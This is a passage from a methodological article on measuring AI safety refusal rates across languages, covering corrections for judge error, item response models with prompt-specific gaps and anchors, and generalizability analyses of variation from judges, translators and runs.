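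Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the plain version is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that the tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be when labels are yes or no. Applying their variance formulas to the Somali example, with 56 randomly chosen answers labelled by people and a very large number labelled by the judge, gives these margins:

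| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 5.9 points |

Measuring the gap between two languages requires correcting the rate in both. With 56 labels in each language, the gap's margin of error would be about 10 points with Rogan–Gladen and 7 with the tuned method. The difference between the methods is larger when the judge is weak. Chen and colleagues tried both on votes from Chatbot Arena, where J was between 0.14 and 0.46 and about 40 to 50 answers had human labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with the tuned method. Crayton also got a wide interval with Rogan–Gladen. Correcting each kind of prompt with its own error rates, estimated from 48 labelled answers per kind, reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with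 an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

The greater precision depends on a stricter assumption, that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being measured. Suppose an evaluator instead chooses equal numbers of Somali refusals and non-refusals for people to label. In that sample, the refusal rate is 50% according to the human labels and 47.5% according to the judge, so the plain method adds 2.5 points to the observed 81.5% and gives 84%. The tuned method, with λ estimated from the same sample, gives 79%. Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 90%, because it uses the judge's accuracy within each group and not the groups' sizes in the sample.

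Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason. They assume that a judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is truly a refusal, so the same error rates hold wherever the judge is used. The Japanese counts contradict that assumption, as do the Farsi refusals that the judge recognized only at the start of an answer. If a new model declines more indirectly than the one in the calibration sample, its refusals are harder to detect, and the formula corrects too little. When J is close to zero, a small change in either error rate can also push the corrected refusal rate below 0% or above 100%.

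For comparing languages, labelling a random sample of each model's answers in each language and analysing it with the tuned method avoids most of these problems, but requires many more labels. No method can correct inconsistent human labels, because they all use those labels as the ground truth. If a Cantonese annotator counts an answer that offers lawful alternatives as a refusal and a Mandarin annotator does not, their disagreement would still create a gap between the two languages even after perfect correction.

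## Prompts that are harder in one language than in another

A faulty translation or a mislabelled answer may affect only a few prompts, and the average refusal rate for a language doesn't show which ones. Researchers can look for them by comparing each prompt across languages. A prompt is "hard" here if models often fail to refuse it. Researchers have to distinguish a single prompt that is unusually hard in one language from a language in which every prompt is harder.

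In this invented example, a model's refusal rates drop in Somali in two different ways:

| Prompt | English | Somali, harder overall | Somali, with an extra problem in the pastry prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rye bread | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Pastry | 75% | 50% | 25% |

In the middle column, the refusal rate falls by 15 points for rye bread and 25 for pastry, but the odds of refusal fall to a third of their English value for both, from 9:1 to 3:1 for rye bread and from 3:1 to 1:1 for pastry. In the last column, the pastry odds fall to 1:3, a ninth of their English value, so the pastry prompt has become harder than the general difficulty of Somali can explain.

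Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when test-takers with the same level of the measured trait respond differently to an item depending on their group (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*). In a refusal benchmark, the items are prompts, the trait is safety and the groups are languages. Van de Vijver (1998), in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, gives an example from a school test. An English question asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live, and the Swedish version translated "webbed feet" as "swimming feet", which gave the answer away.

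### Item response theory

Item response theory puts test-takers and test items on a single scale. In its simplest form, each model has an ability, each prompt has a difficulty, and only the difference between them matters:

probability of refusal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 75% when ability is 1.1 points higher and 90% when it is 2.2 points higher, because each 1.1 points multiplies the odds by three. The English column in the example fits a model with an ability of 2.2, a rye bread prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a pastry prompt with a difficulty of 1.1. Somali adds 1.1 to both difficulties, and the problem in the pastry prompt adds another 1.1 to that prompt's difficulty.

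A program estimates the models' abilities and the prompts' difficulties by searching for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. This requires many models and many prompts.

The two-parameter version also gives each prompt a discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. If a model's ability is 1.1 points above the prompt's difficulty, its chance of refusing is 75% when the discrimination is 1 and 90% when it is 2. Prompts with higher discrimination separate safer models from less safe ones more sharply.

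### A model with a term for each prompt in each language

Zhang and colleagues, a team at Stanford, extended the two-parameter version to several languages:

probability of a safe answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

x = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | The model's general safety |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
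| β (beta) | The prompt's hardness in English |
| γ (gamma) | The language's difficulty, the same for all prompts and models |
| τ (tau) | The prompt-specific gap, or how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict |
| α (alpha) | The prompt's discrimination |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. A non-zero τ is differential item functioning.

The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, however many answers we collect. The last column of the baking example fits a language term of 1.1 and a gap of 1.1 for pastry. It fits equally well if Somali makes every prompt harder by 2.2 and the rye bread prompt is unusually easy in Somali, with a gap of −1.1. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that one can always add a constant to the group term, here the language term, and subtract it from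 every item's gap without changing any prediction.

An anchor is a prompt that the analyst assumes has no gap between languages, and the analyst measures all other gaps relative to it. The choice of anchor therefore affects which prompts appear harder in one language. If the rye bread and pastry prompts differ in their gaps, whichever one the analyst doesn't choose as the anchor will appear to have the gap.

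A wrong anchor can therefore give misleading results without any sign of a problem in the model's fit. Wallin and Huang describe five items, of which three are unaffected and two have shifts of 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst picks the item with the 0.8 shift as the anchor, the three unaffected items appear to have shifts of −0.8, and the estimated difference between the groups also moves by 0.8.

### How the Stanford team chose its anchors

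Zhang and colleagues had no list of prompts known to work equally well in all ten languages, so they chose anchors from the data. They kept the prompts with a safe rate between 5% and 95%, compared each prompt's fitted curve in English with its curve in every other language, and took the 40 prompts whose curves differed least. In the model, they held the gaps for these 40 very close to zero. For the other 275 prompts, they assumed that most gaps are near zero and a few are large.

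The team tested this procedure on simulated data in which it knew which prompts had gaps. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were in fact affected:

| Prompts with a gap | Gaps equally in both directions | 59% positive, 41% negative | All gaps positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

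When half the prompts have a gap in the same direction, the method does worse than picking anchors at random, because it treats the affected prompts as the normal ones. The gaps in the middle column are modeled on those estimated from the real data. Zhang and colleagues note that this column therefore only checks consistency, since those estimates already depend on the anchors.

Two older detection methods that do not use the fitted scale partly supported the choice of anchors. With one of them, anchors showed a change in discrimination in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. The anchors are therefore more stable than the other candidates, but they still show some differences between languages.

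### The test of 61 configurations

The study ran the 315 MultiJail prompts in all ten languages on 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most models were tested at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million answers. The team chose ten runs after simulating data in which a single safety trait drove all the results. In the simulation, the main pattern accounted for only 24% of the variation with one run, but 73% with ten.

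GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 5. Scores of 5 (a clear refusal) and 4 (a refusal with harmless general information) counted as safe, and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues treated the 0.7% of answers that were invalid or absent as missing data, so their safe rate is close to a refusal rate among usable answers.

Two of the paper's authors labelled 300 answers, 30 per language. Native speakers helped them with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and they used Google Translate for the rest. One agreed with the judge on 93% of the answers (kappa 0.80) and the other on 97% (kappa 0.83). Their average kappa was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and about 0.73 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. With only 30 answers per language, most of them probably safe, one or two labels could account for much of that spread.

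Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged 9,450 of the answers, and the three judges agreed with a kappa of 0.75. Agreement was lowest in Javanese, at 0.66, and highest in Korean, at 0.80. With Claude as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase of almost half, though Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting shifts in unsafe rates as small.

A single safety score per model makes sense only if models that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse the others too. They did on MultiJail, where the strongest common factor was 7.4 times as large as the next, well above the team's threshold of 3. The team repeated the study with one run of 3,080 XSafety prompts and 53 configurations, after dropping eight configurations because of technical errors. The ratio was only 3.3 on XSafety, so the case for a single scale is much weaker.

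### Models that do worst in English

The 22 configurations whose unsafe rate was highest in English consisted of all sixteen from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations also had their highest unsafe rate in English, but only eight of these were from Grok, and eight were from GPT.

These counts overstate the evidence, because settings of the same model behave almost identically. Their safety scores differed by an average of 0.04 points, compared with 0.47 points between different models with similar unsafe rates. When the team used one setting per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English. Using English as the reference language has little effect on the result. English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations when the team used each of the other nine languages as the reference.

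The difference is large for Grok's eight non-reasoning configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. Poor comprehension could make a model look safer in Bengali, so the team used GPT-4.1-mini to flag answers that showed the model hadn't understood the language. Across all sixteen Grok configurations, it flagged about 4% of the Javanese answers and fewer than 2% of the Swahili and Bengali ones. Excluding these answers raised the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point, to 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali, all still far below the 22.3% in English.

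Zhang and colleagues also argue that translation faults cannot explain the reversal, because odd wording should make the other languages less safe. That argument is incomplete. If a translation makes a harmful request harmless, a model that would have complied in English gives a harmless answer, and the language looks safer. The number of faulty prompts is better evidence. Native speakers found problems in 106 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts combined. Even if all 106 were Bengali and none drew an unsafe answer, that would lower Grok's 35.4% by about 12 points, and the actual difference is almost 17.

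### The largest prompt-specific gaps

The estimated gaps are stable. When the team split the data in half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90. Including the gaps also improves prediction. Given a safe and an unsafe answer that it had not seen, the full model ranked the safe one higher 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a version without τ. The gaps therefore describe a repeatable pattern in the answers, but that pattern could come from a faulty translation as well as from a real weakness in a model.

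Positive gaps larger than the language term were most common in Javanese and Swahili, the two languages with the least training text. They occurred for 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. For theft, this result depends on one prompt, a request about starting a car without its key. That prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average of any category, at 4.0. Without those seven entries, its average would be about 2.1, close to the lowest.

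The same prompt is the clearest case of mistranslation. The English slang term for starting a car in this way became "warm" in Bengali, and 57% of the answers to the Bengali version were unsafe. A question about warming a car is harmless, so either the models or the judge often guessed the intended meaning.

But mistranslation can't fully explain the gaps for this prompt. The Thai version has a gap of 7.9, nearly as large as the Bengali one at 8.2, but isn't among the severe mistranslations the native speakers found. Perhaps the English slang is so closely tied to crime that models refuse the English version unusually often. Because English is the reference, that would produce a gap in every other language. When the team changed the reference language, an average of only about 55 of the 100 largest gaps remained in the top 100.

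Three native speakers, one each for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, rated all 945 translations into those languages from 1 to 5. They rated 40 as unintelligible or poor (1 or 2) and found noticeable problems in another 66. In total, 11% of the translations had problems, although the benchmark relied on human translators. Six of the 40 poor translations were among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. One of them translated "drugs" as "medicine", and another turned slang for drugging someone's drink into a question about secretly drinking it.

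Some large gaps remain even when the translation is excellent. The native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had the top translation rating and a very large gap. In 12 of them they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to American Social Security numbers. They did not review a matching set of prompts with small gaps, so it is not known whether 12 out of 30 is unusual. Zhang and colleagues describe culture only as a plausible contributing factor.

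Judge disagreement correlated only weakly with gap size overall (0.10), but it was more common where the gaps were largest. The judges disagreed on 17.7% of the answers for the 100 largest gaps and 9.8% of the rest, and the kappa between GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell from 0.76 to 0.45. A person should therefore check the labels before anyone acts on a single extreme gap.

### Weighing the 1% figure

Zhang and colleagues conclude that translation quality is a minor factor because it explains only about 1% of the variance in the prompt-specific gaps. That figure is the square of the average correlation between four automatic quality scores and the gaps, which was about −0.10. The native speakers' ratings had an even weaker correlation with the gaps, −0.01.

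Poor translation can explain little of the overall variance and still have large effects on a few prompts. The average gap was 0.58 for the 40 poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones. Even if poor translation caused that entire difference, it would explain only about 1% of the variance, because only 4% of the prompts were poorly translated. The six severe mistranslations account for almost 90% of the total gap among the 40. They have little effect on an overall rate based on 315 prompts, but even one of them could noticeably change the rate for a category of 17.

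The automatic scores are also noisy, which weakens any correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × accuracy of the quality score × accuracy of the gap estimate

Accuracy here means correlation with the true value. It is about 0.95 for the gaps. If the native speakers' ratings count as the truth, the automatic scores have an accuracy of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. After correcting for both accuracies, a measured correlation of −0.10 would correspond to a true one of −0.36 using the Bengali figure or −0.44 using the Thai one, and translation quality would explain 13% or 19% of the variance instead of 1%. Using the Chinese figure, the correction gives an impossible correlation beyond −1, so these results only roughly indicate how much noise could weaken the measured correlation.

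The correlation of −0.01 for the native speakers' ratings is evidence against a strong hidden relationship. But only one person rated each language, and 89% of the translations got a 4 or 5, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. Ratings of this kind also have a poor record in human testing, where Van de Vijver reports that the items experts consider unsuitable for a group are usually unrelated to the items that statistical methods flag.

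A similar problem arose in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries* (Grisay, de Jong and colleagues, 2007) studied how far the pattern of item difficulties in each of 70 national versions departed from the common pattern. The number of translation errors and how well the test matched the local curriculum together explained 2% of the differences between versions. Whether the language was Indo-European explained 24% on its own. The paper calls the error count "far from perfect", because countries had corrected most of the errors before the test and more than 40 checkers had applied their own standards.

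A more basic limitation is that τ leaves out any fault that affects every prompt or answer in a language equally. If every Somali baking prompt is slightly vague, and this makes each one harder by 1.1 points, the model assigns the whole effect to γ. Every τ is then zero, and translation quality explains none of the variance in τ, even though translation caused the entire gap between English and Somali. A judge that is equally strict about every Somali answer also affects only γ. Comparing τ with translation quality can therefore find uneven faults but not uniform ones. The earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues is better evidence on uniform faults. Replacing MultiJail's human translations with machine translations changed ChatGPT's average unsafe rate by only about one point.

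Translators who soften harmful requests shift many prompts in the same direction, and the anchor method failed in the simulations when that happened. About 11% of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali had problems, and the method worked well with that share. Swahili and Javanese had the most positive gaps but no native-speaker ratings. A benchmark that used uncorrected machine translations, like LinguaSafe's initial drafts, would be at greater risk.

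For MultiJail, the evidence suggests that differences in translation quality from prompt to prompt explain few of the gaps, apart from a handful of severe errors. This is narrower than the claim that translation has little effect on the difference between languages, which the evidence does not support.

### Difficulty order on capability benchmarks

Tests with a single correct answer per question show whether translation changes a question's difficulty, without anyone having to judge what counts as a refusal. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, examined two such tests, MGSM and Global MMLU. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the version of Global MMLU they used has 400 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects in seven languages. About 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters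 answered the questions in each benchmark.

The researchers fitted a separate item response model in each language and compared the resulting rankings of questions by difficulty. Agreement was 0.54 for MGSM and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the six subject areas of Global MMLU, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings in every language and values near 0 are expected by chance. The rank correlation between pairs of languages on MGSM averaged 0.50. It was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

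For comparison, a single common pattern explained 79% of the variance in item difficulty across the 70 PISA versions, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.8 between versions. PISA's organizers translate from two source languages and check every version, and they had already dropped 46 badly flawed items. The contrast may reflect better translation as much as any difference between pupils and language models.

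Dhar and colleagues then tested individual items against English, using as anchors the quarter of items whose rank changed least across languages:

| Benchmark | Items with a significant shift, average | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48% | 34% | 63% (Swahili and Telugu) |
| Global MMLU | 32% | 21% (Spanish) | 69% (Swahili) |

The average shift across all tested items equalled about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. These results account for multiple testing but share the weakness that the anchors were chosen from the data. The assumption that the anchors did not shift is hardest to defend in Swahili, where more than two thirds of the tested MMLU questions appear to have shifted.

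Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from specific items rather than from a language as a whole, so better translations of those items could fix it. But their test removes each language's overall difficulty before comparing items, so it cannot rule out a problem that affects the whole language. They also did not check the translations of the flagged items. Some items may have shifted in difficulty because the models lack Swahili vocabulary, which retranslation would not fix.

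The results don't carry over directly to refusals, but one of them is relevant to the Stanford model, in which Zhang and colleagues give each prompt the same discrimination in all ten languages. For the mathematics problems, discrimination estimates had an average correlation of only about 0.10 between languages, although estimates from two halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within a language. If safety prompts behave like mathematics problems, some of the prompt-specific gaps that Zhang and colleagues estimate are changes in discrimination, and the size of such a gap would depend on how safe the tested model is.

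## Dividing the variation among prompts, judges, runs and languages

A standard error based only on prompts and runs leaves out variation from translators and judges. If someone else had translated the Somali prompts or another judge had labelled the answers, the gap from English might have been larger or smaller. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, lets an analyst compare these sources of error on one scale. The analyst treats each replaceable part of the test as a source of variance, estimates the size of each source, and uses the estimates to predict how precise a different test would be.

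### How the method works

Each source contributes a variance component, the part of the variation in scores due to that source. To estimate the components, the analyst needs a crossed design, in which every judge labels every answer and every translator translates every prompt. If one judge labels the English answers and another labels the Somali ones, the analyst cannot separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the language.

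Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with artificial data. Three language models score 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the same scoring instructions and five runs of each combination. The usual check, which compares the runs of one model with one wording, gives a very good Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93. But that check cannot detect any error that stays the same from run to run. The generalizability coefficient also counts differences between models and wordings as error:

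generalizability coefficient = variance between texts ÷ (variance between texts + error variance)

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Scores per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Using two models with two wordings reduces error much more than running one model with one wording five times, and it costs less. The largest source of error in the example is disagreement between models about particular texts, which extra runs of the same model cannot reduce.

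### The error of one language gap

For the gap between English and one other language, an illustrative version of the formula is

error variance of the gap = prompt-by-language variance ÷ prompts + judge-by-language variance ÷ judges + translator-by-language variance ÷ translators + run variance ÷ (prompts × runs)

The first three components measure how much the gap changes from one prompt, judge or translator to another. A judge's errors don't add to the judge component if they lower both rates by the same amount, because the gap stays the same.

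Suppose three judges label the same baking answers and find gaps of 12, 16 and 20 points. The standard deviation of the three gaps is 4 points, which gives a judge-by-language variance of 0.0016. (Some of that spread comes from disagreements about single answers, which would average out over more prompts, but we can ignore that part here.) Suppose also that the gap varies between translators with a standard deviation of 3 points, a variance of 0.0009. For a single prompt, let the prompt-by-language variance be 0.08 and the run variance 0.04.

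| Prompts | Judges | Translators | Runs | Standard error from prompts and runs | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 15,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 points | 4.5 points |
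| 300 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |

Adding prompts does not reduce the error from the judge or the translator, so with one judge and one translator the standard error cannot fall below 5 points. At 15,000 prompts, roughly the size of M-ALERT, an interval that covers only prompts and runs has a margin of about half a point, but the true margin is about ten points. With 100 prompts, adding two judges reduces the standard error as much as adding 900 prompts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that a language model scores, describes a similar limit on how much extra items help in comparing models.

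The judge term belongs in the sum unless the claim is only that one named judge found a gap of 16 points. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as the only judges of interest raises the coefficient for the last design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then describe only those three models' ratings.

Azime and colleagues found that the choice of judge affected refusal rates in their African benchmark, AfriGuard. According to a baseline judge, models refused few unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages and more in English. The team's own refusal classifier found higher rates in the African languages. The researchers suggest this is partly because their classifier could process longer texts without cutting them off. A limit on the length of text a judge can process, like the cap on answer length in IndicSafe, affects some languages more than others.

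### Judges and rubrics on AILuminate

The most detailed breakdown of the variation in a safety benchmark's results covers only English. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses 141 answers to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark with twelve categories of hazard. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each labelled every answer as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the rubric (the judge's instructions) at three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. This produced about 50,000 labels, of which about 94% were "safe".

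| Component | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge choice | 43.8% | The three judges have different average safe rates |
| Answers | 20.8% | Some answers get "safe" labels more often than others |
| Answer by judge | 16.7% | The judges disagree about particular answers |
| Rubric wording by judge | 12.4% | A change of wording affects some judges more than others |

Each item in the decomposition is a pair of a prompt and an answer, so the 16.7% is not purely a prompt-by-judge effect. Messing uses "prompt variant" to mean a wording of the judge's rubric, not a harmful request.

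The shares also appear to describe the variance of the overall average, not of a single label. For single labels, Messing reports that the answer-by-judge interaction is the largest component, at 44%, and that answers account for 18%. Averaging over three judges divides the interaction by three, to about 15, but leaves the answer component at 18. The ratio of 15 to 18 is close to the ratio of 16.7 to 20.8 in the table. The 44% and the 43.8% are therefore different components that happen to be almost the same size.

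Using three judges and three rubric wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Nine independent labels would have cut it by 67%, but these nine were all for the same answers, so the variation between answers remained. With all three judges, doubling the number of answers would reduce the variance by 38.7%, while five more runs would reduce it by less than 0.1%. In this test and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included every source of variation.

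The finding that judges contribute to the variation is convincing, but the exact shares are uncertain. The sample averages three prompts per hazard category, and the judge component is based on three models. Messing treats these judges as fixed choices, so the 43.8% describes differences among these three and doesn't estimate how much the judges in another panel would differ.

The decomposition covers only English, so it cannot measure how much judges affect a gap between languages. Differences between judges are the largest component in the table, but they cancel out of the gap if they are the same in every language, which English data alone cannot show.

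The decomposition also doesn't measure whether the judges are right, since judges that all make the same mistakes have a judge component of zero. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that a reliability analysis can miss a judge's systematic bias because the bias can itself be reliable. Kishore built such a bias into the artificial data by making the models give longer texts higher scores. The bias increased the variance that the analysis counts as real differences between texts, and the models' scores still passed the usual tests of agreement with human scores. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human scores with the length of the texts.

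### Language shares outside refusal testing

Two studies from 2026 calculate how much of the variation in scores is due to language, one for models' abilities and one for judges' ratings.

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. It split the benchmarks into reasoning and understanding, with the understanding group made up mostly of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

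| Component | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark by model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model by language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark by language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Language | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Differences in models' sensitivity to tokens per word | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The model-by-language component is how much better or worse a given model does in a given language than expected, typically 4 to 5 points. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute it to undisclosed details of the training data, but they could not test this explanation.

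The language row is only 1.5% because the analysis had already accounted for features such as a language's script, family and distance from English, not because language hardly matters. In a simpler analysis without those features, the standard deviation across languages was about 8 points on understanding and 9 on reasoning, compared with less than 2 points in the full analysis.

The 7 to 9% also does not belong in the formula for the error of a gap. If one model is unusually weak in Somali, its Somali gap is supposed to include that weakness. The benchmark-by-language component is closer to an error term because a poor Somali translation of a benchmark would add to it, although subject matter unfamiliar to Somali speakers would too.

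Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, studied the judges instead. Four open models rated texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5, with nine ways of instructing the judge, for a total of more than a million ratings. Most of the texts were references written by people. The researchers calculated eta squared, the share of the total variation in the ratings that is associated with each factor. For translations, the result depends almost entirely on one dataset, SSA-MTE:

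| Factor | All translation data | Without SSA-MTE |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.325 | 0.030 |
| Judge | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| Instructions | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Judge by instructions | 0.017 | 0.114 |

SSA-MTE supplies about three quarters of the translations and is the only one of the three translation datasets with machine output. Its translations into African languages differ in quality, so a judge that rates them differently may be correct. The other two datasets contain human translations, which are good in most languages. Removing SSA-MTE makes the language share a tenth as large and the judge share eight times as large, although the judges' ratings of the remaining texts stay the same.

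Mehrabi and colleagues calculated the language share separately from the judge share, so they did not estimate a judge-by-language component. One of their comparisons suggests that it could be large. On a five-point scale, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Gemma's average rose by 0.76 and Aya's fell by 2.16. But native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, and Yoruba is not among those named (French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian). Bad instructions could therefore explain part of the Yoruba result.

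### Why a share does not carry over

A component's share is its variance divided by the total variance, so it changes when any other component changes. Suppose the judge-by-language standard deviation is 4 points, which is a variance of 16 square points. In a test of very different models, whose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the total variance is 416 and the judge-by-language share is about 4%. In a test of similar models, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total is 20 and the share is 80%. The error in each language gap is 4 points in both tests.

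Shares measured on real data change just as easily. In Messing's tests, the answer-by-judge interaction accounted for 13% of the variance in ratings of political ideology and 44% in safety labels. When Messing analysed the safety labels on the log-odds scale, which suits rates close to 100%, the share rose from 44% to 87%. In a separate check, the share was 23.8% with the original panel of judges and 60.6% with three newer closed models.

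The subject of the test matters too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) crossed models, languages and topics to study how politically neutral the models' answers were, and found that language was the largest systematic source of variation. Excluding refusals did not change that result. In DEPART, the model mattered most for understanding, but the two studies measured different things with different models, so their results don't contradict each other.

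Standard deviations in percentage points are easier to compare than shares because they do not depend on the total. But, like shares, they have to be estimated again for each new test. In Messing's simulations, predictions based on one kind of model had errors of 55% to 154% when applied to another kind, but the advice about which part of the test to expand was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time.

A component estimated from a few judges or models is also very uncertain. The three gaps of 12, 16 and 20 points have a standard deviation of 4, but if gaps are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 2 to 25 points. With ten judges and the same standard deviation, it would run from about 3 to 7. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has the same problem, with five models, four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software in which a model runs). Its generalizability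 coefficient for the models' overall safety was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88, so the safety ranking could be worthless or quite dependable.

### What NIST recommends

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, which gives advice on the statistics of AI evaluations. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators should use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. They should also state whether they are estimating performance on the fixed set of questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or on the wider population of similar questions, which it calls generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

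For generalized accuracy, NIST demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the tested models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but on one their results varied more from question to question, and on the other they were less consistent when answering the same question again.

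These benchmarks measure accuracy, and the summary does not mention judges or translators. To apply the same advice to refusals, an evaluator would have to say which parts of the test the claim covers. A general claim such as "The model refuses harmful requests less often in Somali" needs terms for variation among judges and among translators, but neither term is needed for "The model refused 20 fewer of these 100 prompts in this Somali translation, according to this judge."

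### The missing refusal study

No published study appears to vary translators, judges and prompts together when measuring refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* comes close, with nine combinations of English, Chinese and Spanish, and two judges. But it used only Google Cloud Translation, and each model answered each prompt only once. An analyst therefore cannot estimate how much variation comes from the translator or from repeated runs. With a single run, run variance cannot be separated from a model's reaction to one particular version of a prompt.

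Even the judge component would be estimated very imprecisely, because there are only two judges. For Mistral's Spanish prompts, they found differences of 13.7 and 12.1 points. The standard deviation of these differences is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 36 points.

Other studies each cover some of the components. Zhang and colleagues varied prompts, languages, runs and, for some answers, judges, but used only one translation of each prompt. Deng and colleagues compared human and machine translations using a single judge, and their result suggests that the translator component was small for ChatGPT in 2023. But that result is an average over nine languages, so larger differences in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Combining estimates from these studies would require assuming that the components are similar across models, prompts and languages, and evidence from other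 benchmarks gives little reason to expect that.

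## Tests a benchmark designer can run

A designer who finds a gap in refusal rates between languages can test each suspected cause by changing one part of the procedure and keeping the rest the same. If the gap grows or shrinks when only the translation changes, translation is part of the cause.

Each of these tests needs a baseline, because some labels change between runs even when the designer changes nothing. Suppose a model answers the same 300 Somali baking prompts twice and 18 labels (6%) change. A new translation that changes 21 labels changes few more than a second run would, but one that changes 60 has clearly affected the answers.

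### Two translations of each prompt

Two translators independently translate every prompt. The model answers both versions at the same settings, and the same judge labels the answers. The difference between the two refusal rates measures how much the language gap depends on the translator. The share of prompts whose label changes, compared with the baseline, measures how much individual results depend on the translator. That share can be large even if the two rates are equal, because faults that raise refusals can offset faults that lower them overall while still distorting individual categories.

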